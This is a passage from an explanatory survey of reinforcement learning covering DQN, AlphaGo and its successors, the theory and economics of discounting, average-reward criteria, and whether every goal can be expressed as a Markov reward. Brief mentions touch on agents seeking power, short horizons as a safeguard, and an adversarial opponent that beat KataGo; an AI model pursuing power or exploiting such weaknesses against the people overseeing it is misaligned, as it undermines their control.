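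The second was a target network. Q-learning moves an estimate toward a target calculated from the next state's estimate, but in a neural network, changing one estimate also changes the other. Suppose the estimate for an action is 5, there is no immediate reward, and the best estimate for the next state is 10. The target is 0.99 × 10, or 9.9, so the gap is 4.9. If an update raises both estimates by 1, the target rises to 10.89 and the gap is still 4.89. DQN therefore calculated its targets from an older copy of the network, which it replaced only at intervals. With the target held at 9.9, the same update reduces the gap to 3.9.

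The third was reward clipping. Some games award points in ones and others in hundreds, so DeepMind's researchers counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1. This let them use the same settings for every game, but it also meant that the program got the same reward for hitting a 10-point target as a 100-point one. It learned to score often, although the researchers judged it by its total points.

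In the 2015 tests, a separate network trained on each game for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. The human comparison was a professional games tester who had practiced each game for about two hours. Scores were scaled so that 0% was random play and 100% was the tester's score. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 games it scored above 75%, the paper's threshold for "human-level" play.

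Scores varied widely around the average, from about 2,500% in Video Pinball to zero in Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout, where the player knocks down a wall with a ball, DQN learned to dig a tunnel around the side so that the ball destroyed the wall from behind. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull before earning any points. DQN explored by occasionally pressing buttons at random, which almost never produces the long sequence of moves this requires, so it had no rewards to learn from.

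### AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) combined learning with a search that examines only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations.

Their program, AlphaGo, had a policy network that first learned from 30 million positions in human games and could predict an expert's next move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. After a win, training made all of the network's moves in that game slightly more likely, and after a loss slightly less likely. Michie's matchboxes had learned in much the same way. The improved network won more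 than 80% of its games against the version trained only on human games.

A second network, the value network, learned to predict the winner from a position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, but it memorized the results because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome. They fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

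During a match, AlphaGo used both networks in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It repeatedly explored possible continuations, at each step choosing the move with the highest score. A move's score was the average result of earlier explorations through it plus a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gave the move and N is the number of times the search had already tried it. A move with P = 0.4 that the search has tried seven times gets 0.4/8 = 0.05, while an untried move with P = 0.1 gets 0.1. If their average results are equal, the search tries the second move next. When the search reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. AlphaGo then played the move it had explored most often.

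AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves. Reinforcement learning therefore helped the finished program mainly through the value network, which was more useful when trained on the self-play network's games.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

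Lee won the fourth game after an unexpected 78th move. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote online that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79 but only realized this at about move 87. He explained that he was describing only the output of the value network, whose estimate of the chance of winning had been about 70% and then fell sharply. The value function had therefore overestimated AlphaGo's chances for about eight moves.

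### What the later programs did without

DeepMind's next programs relied less and less on what people had supplied. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games and no quick simulated games, and a single network both suggested moves and predicted the winner. The network learned to predict the moves that the program's own search selected. Since the search played better than the network alone, copying it improved the network, which improved the next search. This is a form of Howard's policy iteration, with the search as the improvement step. After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee.

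AlphaZero, also from 2017, dropped the features specific to Go and learned chess and the Japanese game shogi with the same method. It still used the rules of each game to look ahead. MuZero (2019) learned its own model of how a game would continue. It matched or exceeded AlphaZero in all three games and also learned to play Atari games. It still received the list of legal moves in the actual position and, like all the others, the reward.

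By 2026, later work had superseded all four of the original programs. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Backgammon programs built on Tesauro's approach have overtaken TD-Gammon. For Atari, *Learning to Play* (2026) points to DeepMind's Agent57, a 2020 system that used a controller to manage how it learned each game. It beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, including Montezuma's Revenge. In Go, the free program KataGo plays far better than any professional, but Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games by steering it into unusual positions. A strong amateur learned to beat it the same way. Tesauro had warned that self-play might cover too narrow a range of positions.

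### Why did games suit the model?

In 1959 Samuel wrote that an activity suitable for studying machine learning needs a definite goal and definite, known rules. He added that "many problems of economic importance" do not have such rules.

A game already defines success, so the researcher doesn't have to invent the reward. The state is also nearly complete. A backgammon board shows everything that matters except the next roll. In Go, the program also needs some record of earlier positions, because the rules forbid some repetitions, and in most Atari games it needs a few frames. By contrast, the owner of a workshop can't be sure that "good" and "worn" describe everything that affects the machine.

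Games are also easy to restart. TD-Gammon played 200,000 games of 50 or 60 moves each, which required more than 10 million decisions. A workshop that makes one decision a day would need about 30,000 years to make as many. Bad moves in a simulated game also do no damage. DQN chose one action in ten at random for most of its training, which would be expensive on a real machine.

Finally, the rules of a game stay the same, so what a program learns in its first game still holds in its last. Prices and machines change, and Tesauro noted that a program learning to trade may have only a fixed amount of market history to learn from. He recommended starting with practical tasks that researchers could simulate, such as planning a robot's path. The results then depend on how closely the simulation matches the real task.

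Board games also end, and each game produced only one reward, so TD-Gammon and AlphaGo could learn from the final result without a discount factor. The workshop runs indefinitely, so its owner has to decide how much to value future earnings relative to today's.

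## Why is future reward discounted, and by how much?

The owner of the workshop should repair a worn machine if γ is 0.9, but not if it is 0.8. To find the dividing line, suppose that the owner never repairs. A good machine earns 6 more than a worn one today and has an even chance of still being good tomorrow, so it is worth 6/(1 − 0.5γ) more in total. A repair costs 9 today, the 5 paid and the 4 not earned, and provides that advantage one day later. It is worthwhile if

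γ × 6/(1 − 0.5γ) > 9

which is true when γ is greater than 6/7, or about 0.857. The table of rewards and probabilities does not show which side of that line the owner should be on. Economists were arguing about the same number long before anybody wrote down a Markov decision process.

### Samuelson's formula

Nineteenth-century economists gave many reasons why people favor the present. In 1834 John Rae mentioned the uncertainty of life and the excitement of a pleasure within reach, with self-restraint and the wish to leave an inheritance pulling the other way. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, describe how Paul Samuelson compressed all these motives into one number in 1937. In the form that economists now use, a person's total utility is

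u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1 + ρ) + u(c₂)/(1 + ρ)² + …

where c₀, c₁ and so on are what the person consumes in each period, u is the satisfaction it brings, and ρ (rho) is the discount rate. With γ = 1/(1 + ρ), this is the discounted total of an MDP, with satisfaction as the reward.

*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure how much satisfaction people get from extra income, not to explain patience. He proposed giving somebody a sum of money, letting the unspent part earn interest, and watching how the person spends it over time. Suppose the interest rate is 5% a year and the person discounts future satisfaction at 2% a year. A person who maximizes total discounted satisfaction will spend so that the satisfaction from one more dollar falls by 3% a year. If spending doubles in 23 years, an extra dollar must give roughly half as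 much satisfaction at the higher level. The experimenter could find the 2% by varying the interest rate until spending stayed level.

Samuelson warned that it was "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize such a total, and he denied that the total had any connection with welfare. Economists nevertheless adopted the formula almost immediately, to describe how people choose and to judge public policies. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

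### Ramsey's objection

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones. He called such discounting "ethically indefensible" and thought it came only from a weak imagination.

Without discounting, a nation that lasts forever can have infinite total enjoyment under many plans, so we cannot rank the plans by their totals. Ramsey avoided this by assuming a highest obtainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and adding up how far each year falls short of it. The total shortfall is finite under a plan that reaches Bliss or approaches it fast enough, and the best plan minimizes this shortfall. In Ramsey's illustration of this method, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far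 more than anyone would normally suggest.

Ramsey had been more relaxed about discounting in an earlier after-dinner talk, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*. He said that the world will one day cool and everything will die, but "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing".

### Keeping to a plan

In a later part of the 1928 paper, Ramsey did allow discounting, but only at a constant rate. Suppose people in 1928 had used a high rate for the next fifty years and a lower one after that. They would have compared enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the low rate. People alive in 2000 would apply the high rate to the same fifty years, and might overturn the plan made in 1928.

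Samuelson noticed that a person who discounts future reward at a constant rate will stick to the original plan. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that, if the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is, discounting at a constant rate is the only kind under which people who reconsider their plans will always confirm them.

For example, suppose a person can have either $100 on one day or $110 on the next. When the first payment is n days away, the two are worth 100γⁿ and 110γⁿ⁺¹. The factor γⁿ cancels, so the person prefers to wait for the $110 if γ is greater than 100/110, or about 0.909, whatever the value of n.

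Under **hyperbolic discounting**, the discount rate is lower for more distant rewards. One version gives a reward n days away the weight 1/(1 + 0.2n). Thirty days before the $100 is available, it is worth 14.3 and the $110, which comes a day later, is worth 15.3, so the person plans to wait for the $110. Once the $100 is available, it is worth 100 and the $110 is worth only 91.7, so the person takes the $100.

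Frederick and colleagues report such reversals in people and in pigeons. In a 1981 study by Richard Thaler, the typical respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years in place of $15 now. These answers imply yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. But the fall in rates over longer delays may have another cause. Daniel Read found in 2001 that people discount more in total when a period is divided into parts. They discounted three successive eight-month periods at about equal rates, but those rates compounded to a higher rate than the one they applied to the full two years.

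The workshop shows how a falling rate can defeat a plan. Suppose that γ is 0.9 but the owner cuts the value of everything after today by a further 10%. The weights are then 1, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. On a day when the machine is worn, the owner compares three plans:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Repair now and whenever the machine is worn | 38.3 |
| Run it today, then repair from tomorrow on | 38.9 |
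| Never repair | 36.4 |

The owner runs the machine today, meaning to repair it tomorrow. The next day the figures are the same, so the owner puts off the repair again. The owner thus ends up following the third plan, which the owner considers the worst of the three.

Strotz suggested two remedies. The owner could make a binding commitment, such as paying a repair crew today to come tomorrow. Otherwise, the owner could choose the best plan among those he or she will actually carry out.

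### Where a constant factor comes from

In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived a constant discount factor from conditions on how a person ranks endless programs of consumption. The ranking has to be continuous, meaning that very small changes in a program make only small differences. What happens in the first period must make some difference. There must also be a best and a worst program. Two further conditions do most of the work:

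- **Independence.** If two programs are identical in some periods, what happens in those periods does not affect which program the person prefers.
- **Stationarity.** If two programs start with the same first period, removing it and moving everything else forward by one period does not change which is better.

If preferences satisfy stationarity and a weak form of independence, utility is recursive, meaning that the value of a program depends only on the satisfaction from the first period and the value of the rest. This has the form of a Bellman equation, but the weight on the future can still vary with how good the program is.

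The full form of independence makes total utility a sum of one term per period. Stationarity then requires the sum from the second period onward to rank programs the same way as the full sum. This is possible only if each period's utility function is the same multiple of the previous period's. That multiple is γ, and continuity requires it to be below 1.

Koopmans admitted that one "cannot claim a high degree of realism" for independence. For example, someone who ate Italian food last night may prefer Thai food tonight. In an MDP, the modeler can handle this by including last night's dinner in the state. Koopmans also assumed that outcomes were certain, but the workshop's outcomes are uncertain.

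### What γ stands for

Plans stay consistent at any constant discount rate, including zero, so consistency doesn't determine how large γ should be. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) distinguish a discount factor that is part of the problem from an artificial one that researchers add to help solve it.

| Reason for discounting | What γ measures | Example with one step a day |
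|---|---|---|
| Impatience | How much the owner cares about tomorrow compared with today | The owner's choice |
| Interest | Today's value of 1 unit of money paid tomorrow | 0.99987 at 5% a year |
| Chance of stopping | Probability that the process continues for another day | 0.999 if the workshop has a 1-in-1,000 chance of closing each day |
| Finite sums | Nothing in the problem | Any value below 1 |
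| Easier learning | Nothing in the problem | Whatever works in trials |

Impatience is the only reason for discounting that is a claim about what matters, and Ramsey's objection applies only to it. Interest and the chance of stopping are facts about the world that an owner can get right or wrong. Ramsey distinguished between discounting enjoyment and discounting money, because a pound invested today can become more than a pound next year. Discounting to keep sums finite or to make learning easier is a matter of convenience.

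Interest cannot justify the workshop's γ of 0.9, because money would have to earn 11% a day, enough to double in less than a week. At any ordinary interest rate, the owner should repair.

The chance that the process will stop could justify discounting. As in Shapley's games, γ is 0.9 if the workshop has a 10% chance of closing for good each night. However, Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a fixed γ may be inaccurate if the chance of stopping depends on the state or the action. If a worn machine drives customers away and makes closing more likely, the owner needs a lower γ for the days when it is worn.

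Any γ below 1 keeps the total reward finite in an endless task, but researchers often choose a lower value than they need because it makes learning easier. Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes up to 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9, about 690 at 0.99 and about 6,900 at 0.999. A lower γ also makes estimates from experience less noisy, since distant rewards depend on many chance events. However, it biases the estimates because they leave out most of what happens later.

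Choosing γ for convenience can change which policy is best. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), which calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack", gives the example of a walk to a goal five steps away. The steps cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying put costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the walk costs 15 and staying costs an infinite amount. With γ = 0.9, the walk costs 11.4 and staying costs only 10, so the optimal policy is to stay put. Walking is optimal only if γ is above about 0.916.

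### The effective horizon

People often call the sum of all the discount weights, 1/(1 − γ), the **effective horizon**. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The repair becomes worthwhile at γ = 6/7, where the effective horizon is seven days.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37, and the rewards beyond that point together have 37% of the total weight. A reward 500 steps away has a weight of only 0.0066, so it would have to be about 150 times as large as an immediate reward to matter as much.

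An agent's effective horizon in seconds depends on the length of each step. DeepMind's Atari program used γ = 0.99 and chose an action about 15 times a second, so its effective horizon of 100 steps lasted less than seven seconds of play. A reward half a minute away counted for about 1% as much as an immediate one. Theorems about whether agents seek power also depend on the length of the agent's horizon, and some researchers suggest training with short horizons as a safeguard.

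### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

An owner can avoid discounting, and so avoid choosing γ, by maximizing **average reward**, the long-run reward per step, which Howard called the gain. Under the repair policy, the machine is good on two thirds of days and under repair on the other third, so the average is 10 × 2/3 − 5 × 1/3 = 5 a day. If the owner never repairs the machine, it eventually wears out and earns 4 a day forever, so repairing is better.

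Average reward is not affected by anything that happens only for a limited time. An owner who runs a worn machine for a year before starting to repair it earns about 365 less than one who starts at once, but both average 5 a day in the long run.

**Blackwell optimality** does distinguish between them. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ close enough to 1, like the one Blackwell proved to exist. Always repairing is Blackwell optimal because it is best for every γ above 6/7, whereas waiting a year first is worse than repairing at once for all of those values. A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest average reward.

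It can be hard to tell how close to 1 γ must be. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, show that a policy can be best at one γ, stop being best as γ rises, and become best again at a still higher γ. They prove that every finite MDP has a threshold above which every policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell optimal. They also give a value certain to exceed the threshold, based on the number of states and the number of digits needed to write the rewards and probabilities. A planner with the complete table of rewards and probabilities can therefore choose a safe γ and use ordinary methods. A learning program usually lacks that table, and the safe value may be so close to 1 that calculation becomes very slow.

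### The case against discounting

Sutton and Barto's textbook argues against discounting when a program has to approximate the values of states in a continuing task, one that never ends or resets. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019), which Sutton coauthored, develops the argument.

A table can represent any policy, including one that is best from every state. When there are too many states to list, a neural network usually can't represent every policy, so it may not be able to represent that one. The program then has to find the best policy the network can represent, and discounted values may not determine which one that is.

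Suppose that two kinds of day alternate and a program cannot tell them apart. It has to choose one setting for its machine and keep it. Setting A earns 10 on odd days and nothing on even days, and setting B earns nothing on odd days and 10.5 on even days. With γ at 0.9, the values are:

| Setting | Value from an odd day | Value from an even day | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52.6 | 47.4 | 5.00 |
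| B | 49.7 | 55.3 | 5.25 |

Setting A is better when starting from an odd day and setting B is better when starting from an even day, so neither is better from every state. Average reward gives each setting a single score, and B's is higher.

One could also give each policy a single score by averaging its discounted values over the states. Naik and colleagues reject using the starting state alone, since a program that runs forever may never return to it. The natural alternative is to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends there. For the repair policy at γ = 0.9, this gives 2/3 × 53.4 + 1/3 × 43.1, or 50, which equals the average reward of 5 divided by 1 − γ. The same relation holds for any policy and any γ, so this score ranks policies by average reward regardless of γ.

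However, the usual algorithms do not maximize that time-weighted score. At γ = 0.5, never repairing is worth 16 when the machine starts out good and 8 when it starts out worn, while repairing is worth 14 and 2. Q-learning would therefore learn not to repair. But repairing has the higher time-weighted score, 10 against 8, because it keeps the machine good most of the time.

Raising γ would help, but nobody knows in advance how far to raise it. In an example from Naik and colleagues, a program repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 later. Both choices lead back to the start after the same number of steps, and the 2 arrives on the last step. If the return takes five steps, waiting gives more discounted reward when γ is above about 0.84. If it takes 100 steps, γ has to be above about 0.993, and a program with γ = 0.99 will keep taking the 1. Learning also tends to become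 unstable as γ approaches 1. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximizing average reward directly, and point to versions of Q-learning that do so.

### What discounting still does better

In a task that ends, the total reward is finite and gives each policy a single score, so these objections do not apply. Average reward is the wrong measure for such tasks. Dewanto and Gallagher note that researchers often represent the end of an episode as a state that gives zero reward forever, so every policy has a long-run average of zero.

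Maximizing average reward can also lead to strange choices about small risks. Suppose one policy earns 10 a day but has a one-in-a-million chance each day of ruining the workshop forever, while another safely earns 1 a day. Ruin is certain eventually, so the risky policy has a long-run average of 0, which is lower than the safe policy's 1. At γ = 0.99, the risky policy is worth about 1,000 and the safe one 100. Most owners would probably prefer the risky policy, since the workshop would last about 2,700 years on average. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out more generally that a small change in policy can change the average reward drastically.

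Discounted methods also work regardless of which states can be reached from which others. Many average-reward methods rely on assumptions about this, and a program without the transition probabilities may be unable to check them.

If γ reflects an actual interest rate or chance of closing, the owner wants to maximize the discounted total, and replacing it with the average reward would change the problem. The case against discounting is strongest when the designer cares about long-run performance and chose γ only to make learning easier.

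### Can one number be enough?

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, questions whether γ should be the same everywhere. In one example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can jump down but never climb back up. Pitis assigns a utility of 50 to staying on the high path, 0 to staying on the middle path and 100 to staying on the low path, and also assigns utilities to plans that jump down at some point.

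These preferences don't look irrational, but Pitis proves that no MDP with one state for each path and a fixed γ can reproduce them. If γ is 0.9, for example, the rewards that fit the best plans make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

Pitis starts from axioms for choice under uncertainty and adds conditions on planning. One condition is that the agent must have the same preferences between plans just before and just after it takes an action. The resulting discount factor can depend on the state and the action, and can exceed 1 temporarily, provided that the agent discounts in the long run.

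Pitis also proves that an MDP with a fixed γ can always give the best policy its correct value, so this is a smaller problem for the usual model than it first appears. But that MDP can give worse policies the wrong values, as with the high and middle paths. This may not affect a program that only needs to act well, but a program that infers a person's goals from comparisons between imperfect plans could draw the wrong conclusions.

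### Discounting the length of an answer

Language models that solve mathematics problems often write out long reasoning before they answer, and companies pay for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses discounting to shorten this reasoning. A correct final answer earns a reward of γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Each problem ends, so the total reward would be finite even without discounting, and γ instead represents the real cost of generating tokens.

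If γ is too low, the model will learn to give up accuracy for shorter reasoning. Suppose a model can reason for 400 tokens and always be right, or for 100 tokens and be right 75% of the time. At γ = 0.999, the long method earns 0.670 on average and the short one 0.679, so training favors the less accurate method. At γ = 0.9999, the long method earns 0.961 and the short one 0.743. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy maximizes the chance of a correct answer, with the shortest reasoning that achieves that maximum.

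They tested the idea on small open models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, discounting shortened Qwen2.5 7B's answers by 22%, from 218 tokens to 170, and accuracy stayed at 91%. It shortened Llama 3 8B's answers by 13%, and accuracy stayed at 81%. On four sets of harder problems, it shortened Phi-4's answers by about a third or more. Accuracy rose on three of the sets and fell by about one percentage point on the fourth.

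Ayoub and colleagues chose γ by trial and error, lowering it as far as they could without reducing accuracy in training. Lower values shortened the answers further but could make them less accurate. They also limited how fast the model could change, because otherwise it could learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. They discounted only the reasoning, since discounting the whole response made the models occasionally leave zeros off long numbers.

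## Can every goal be written as a reward?

The owner of the workshop wants money, so the rewards of 10, 4 and −5 were easy to choose. But an owner may also care about injuries, promises to customers and the risk of a very bad month. Sutton's **reward hypothesis** is that a single number (a scalar) at each step can cover all of this. In his words, maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal" is a good way to think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

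Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates the sentence to 2004. The computer scientist Michael Littman lectured on it in 2017, and it appears in Sutton and Barto's textbook. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain why it matters so much. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy's definition and Sutton's hypothesis are both right, solving RL is enough to build AI.

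### The case for one number

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a reward can be written for any single policy without randomness. One such reward gives 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. For "repair when worn", the program would get 1 for running a good machine or repairing a worn one, and 0 for running a worn one.

That reward is useless in practice, because whoever writes it must already know the best policy. A useful reward describes success and leaves the program to find out how to achieve it. In Go, for example, the program received a reward of 1 for winning. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) lists many other goals that rewards can describe, including weighted combinations of aims and trade-offs between the present and the future. People can also supply the reward by judging what the program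 does, which helps with goals they can recognize but can't define.

Silver and colleagues, who include Sutton, also propose the "reward-is-enough" hypothesis, that pursuing even one simple reward in a rich enough environment can produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. This differs from the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can express every goal. A squirrel whose only goal is to minimize hunger has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually found a company. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames when rewarded only for winning.

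In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls this hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and complains that Silver and colleagues support it by repetition instead of specific evidence. The complaint is partly fair. Almost any ability helps earn some reward somewhere, so it is hard to imagine an observation that would count against the hypothesis. AlphaZero is real evidence, but Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are far narrower than the natural world. They also give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and an agent that learned too slowly would never progress from simple tasks, such as picking up pebbles, to complex ones, such as founding a company.

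Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* against using a single number as the reward. Some readers replied that the hypothesis proposed by Silver and colleagues does not mention scalars. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) answer in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that Silver and colleagues define reward as a scalar elsewhere in their paper. Whether a single number is enough depends on the goal, and mathematicians have worked out which goals it can express.

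### What preferences have to be like

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms for how a person ranks uncertain prospects. Anyone who satisfies them ranks prospects by the expected value of a number called utility. Bowling and colleagues apply these axioms to whole histories of what an agent observes and does, and add a fifth about time.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal it rules out |
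|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Serving both justice and mercy while refusing to compare them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better | Earning as much as possible within a limit on average harm |
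| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Putting safety first and using earnings only to break ties |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step | Keeping to whichever side of the road one chose first |

Independence is the least obvious of the first four. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety score at zero or above. In figures taken from an example by Bowling and colleagues, a fast trip earns 1 and scores −1 for safety, while a careful trip earns nothing and scores 1. Always driving fast breaks the limit, so the company prefers to choose between fast and careful by coin toss, which earns 0.5 on average with an average safety score of 0. But if bad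 weather forces half of all trips to be careful, the company can drive fast on the other half without breaking the limit. That earns 0.5 on average, while tossing the coin on that half earns only 0.25. The company's preference has reversed even though both options were mixed with the same outcome in the same proportion, which violates independence. A linear program for an MDP could include the safety limit as a constraint, but no reward ranks all the company's options correctly.

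The fifth axiom makes it possible to divide utility into steps. Write u(h) for the utility of a future h, and u(t·h) for the utility of the same future with the step t in front of it. For any two futures A and B, the axiom gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

Rearranging the terms gives

u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B)

So this quantity is the same whatever future follows the step. Call it r(t), the reward for the step. Then

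u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

which has the form of the Bellman equation. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when a **Markov reward**, one that depends only on the latest step, can represent it. The discount factor may vary from step to step, as in Pitis's earlier work on discounting.

The preferences can belong to the agent or to a designer who sends the agent its rewards. In the workshop they belong to the owner, and the theorem applies even if the program that controls the machine has no preferences of its own.

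Psychologists have found that people often violate the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behavior of somebody pursuing it, so a person can have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. That reply accounts for mistakes, but not for somebody who thinks carefully about justice and mercy and still declines to rank them.

### Keeping to the same side

Suppose a hospital robot goes back and forth between two corridors and can keep left or right in each. The hospital does not mind which side the robot uses, as long as it is the same in both corridors. The state is the corridor the robot is in. The rewards for keeping left and right are l₁ and r₁ in the first corridor, and l₂ and r₂ in the second. If the robot starts in the first corridor, its total discounted reward for one round trip is as follows.

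| Policy | Total for one round trip |
|---|---|
| Left in both | l₁ + γl₂ |
| Right in both | r₁ + γr₂ |
| Left, then right | l₁ + γr₂ |
| Right, then left | r₁ + γl₂ |

Every later round trip repeats the first, so we can rank the policies by these totals. The totals of the two matching policies add up to l₁ + r₁ + γ(l₂ + r₂), and so do those of the two mixed policies. If both matching policies earn the highest possible total, V, then the totals of the mixed policies also add up to 2V. Neither mixed policy can earn more than V, so each earns V and is also optimal.

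Letting the two matching policies earn different amounts does not help. If each still had to earn more than either mixed policy, the matching pair's total would exceed the mixed pair's, which is impossible.

The robot's task violates the fifth axiom. If the robot keeps left in the first corridor, it is better to keep left in the second, and if it keeps right in the first, it is better to keep right again. The first step therefore reverses the preference between two futures, but the axiom allows it only to weaken that preference or leave it unchanged.

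Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the mirror image of this example, in which the agent has to take a different action in each state. They consider three ways to specify a task:

- a set of acceptable policies
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of sequences of states and actions, which may also leave some pairs unranked

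"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (Abel et al., 2021) considers three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. It proves that for each kind there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Always going north, south, east or west is acceptable, but no Markov reward ranks those four policies above all the others.

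Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm uses linear programming to look for a reward that makes them equally good and better than every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them by a single action. This takes a reasonable amount of computation, but it requires the complete table of transition probabilities.

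They used this algorithm to test how common the problem is. Most of the tests used an environment with four states and three actions, and for each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the policies in a set became less alike. So inexpressible tasks don't occur only in specially built examples. However, a random set of policies may not resemble anything a person would want, so we can't infer from this experiment how often real goals have this problem.

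In a second experiment, a Q-learning program had to cross a small grid with a fire in it, and 35% of its moves slipped sideways. Abel and colleagues chose two very cautious policies as acceptable and used the algorithm to design a reward for them. With that reward, the program quickly learned one of the two. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a similar policy that matched neither. The designed reward had an advantage because the algorithm calculated it from the chosen policies.

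### Risk and competing goals

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank every policy correctly, which is stricter than requiring only that the best policy score highest. Their reason is that a program rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward should at least favor the better of two imperfect ones.

Attitudes to risk fail this test. Skalse and Abate compare a certain 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so an agent that maximizes expected reward takes it. A cautious owner might instead maximize the expected square root of total earnings, which gives less weight to each extra unit of money. The owner's choice then depends on how much the workshop has already earned:

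| Earned so far | Value of a certain 5 | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 = 2.24 | ½√11 = 1.66 |
| 100 | √105 = 10.25 | ½√111 + ½√100 = 10.27 |

The owner takes the certain 5 at first but gambles after earning 100. These preferences satisfy the first four axioms but violate the fifth. A reward that depends only on the machine's condition and the owner's action can't reproduce them, because neither includes past earnings.

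Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, the total under one is a positive multiple of the total under the other, plus a constant. Such a change doesn't affect which gambles an agent accepts, so a designer cannot make the agent more cautious by rescaling the reward. Environments that branch like a tree, with only one path to each state, are an exception. A designer who knows such an environment in detail can adjust the reward in each state for the path that led there.

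They prove a similar result for combinations of goals that each have their own reward. A single Markov reward can represent the combination only if it is a weighted sum, such as earnings plus three times safety. Except in trivial cases, it cannot express "improve whichever is doing worse" or "get safety above this level, then maximize earnings". This supports Vamplew and colleagues' objection wherever a goal includes a firm limit, because in a weighted sum enough extra earnings can always make up for less safety.

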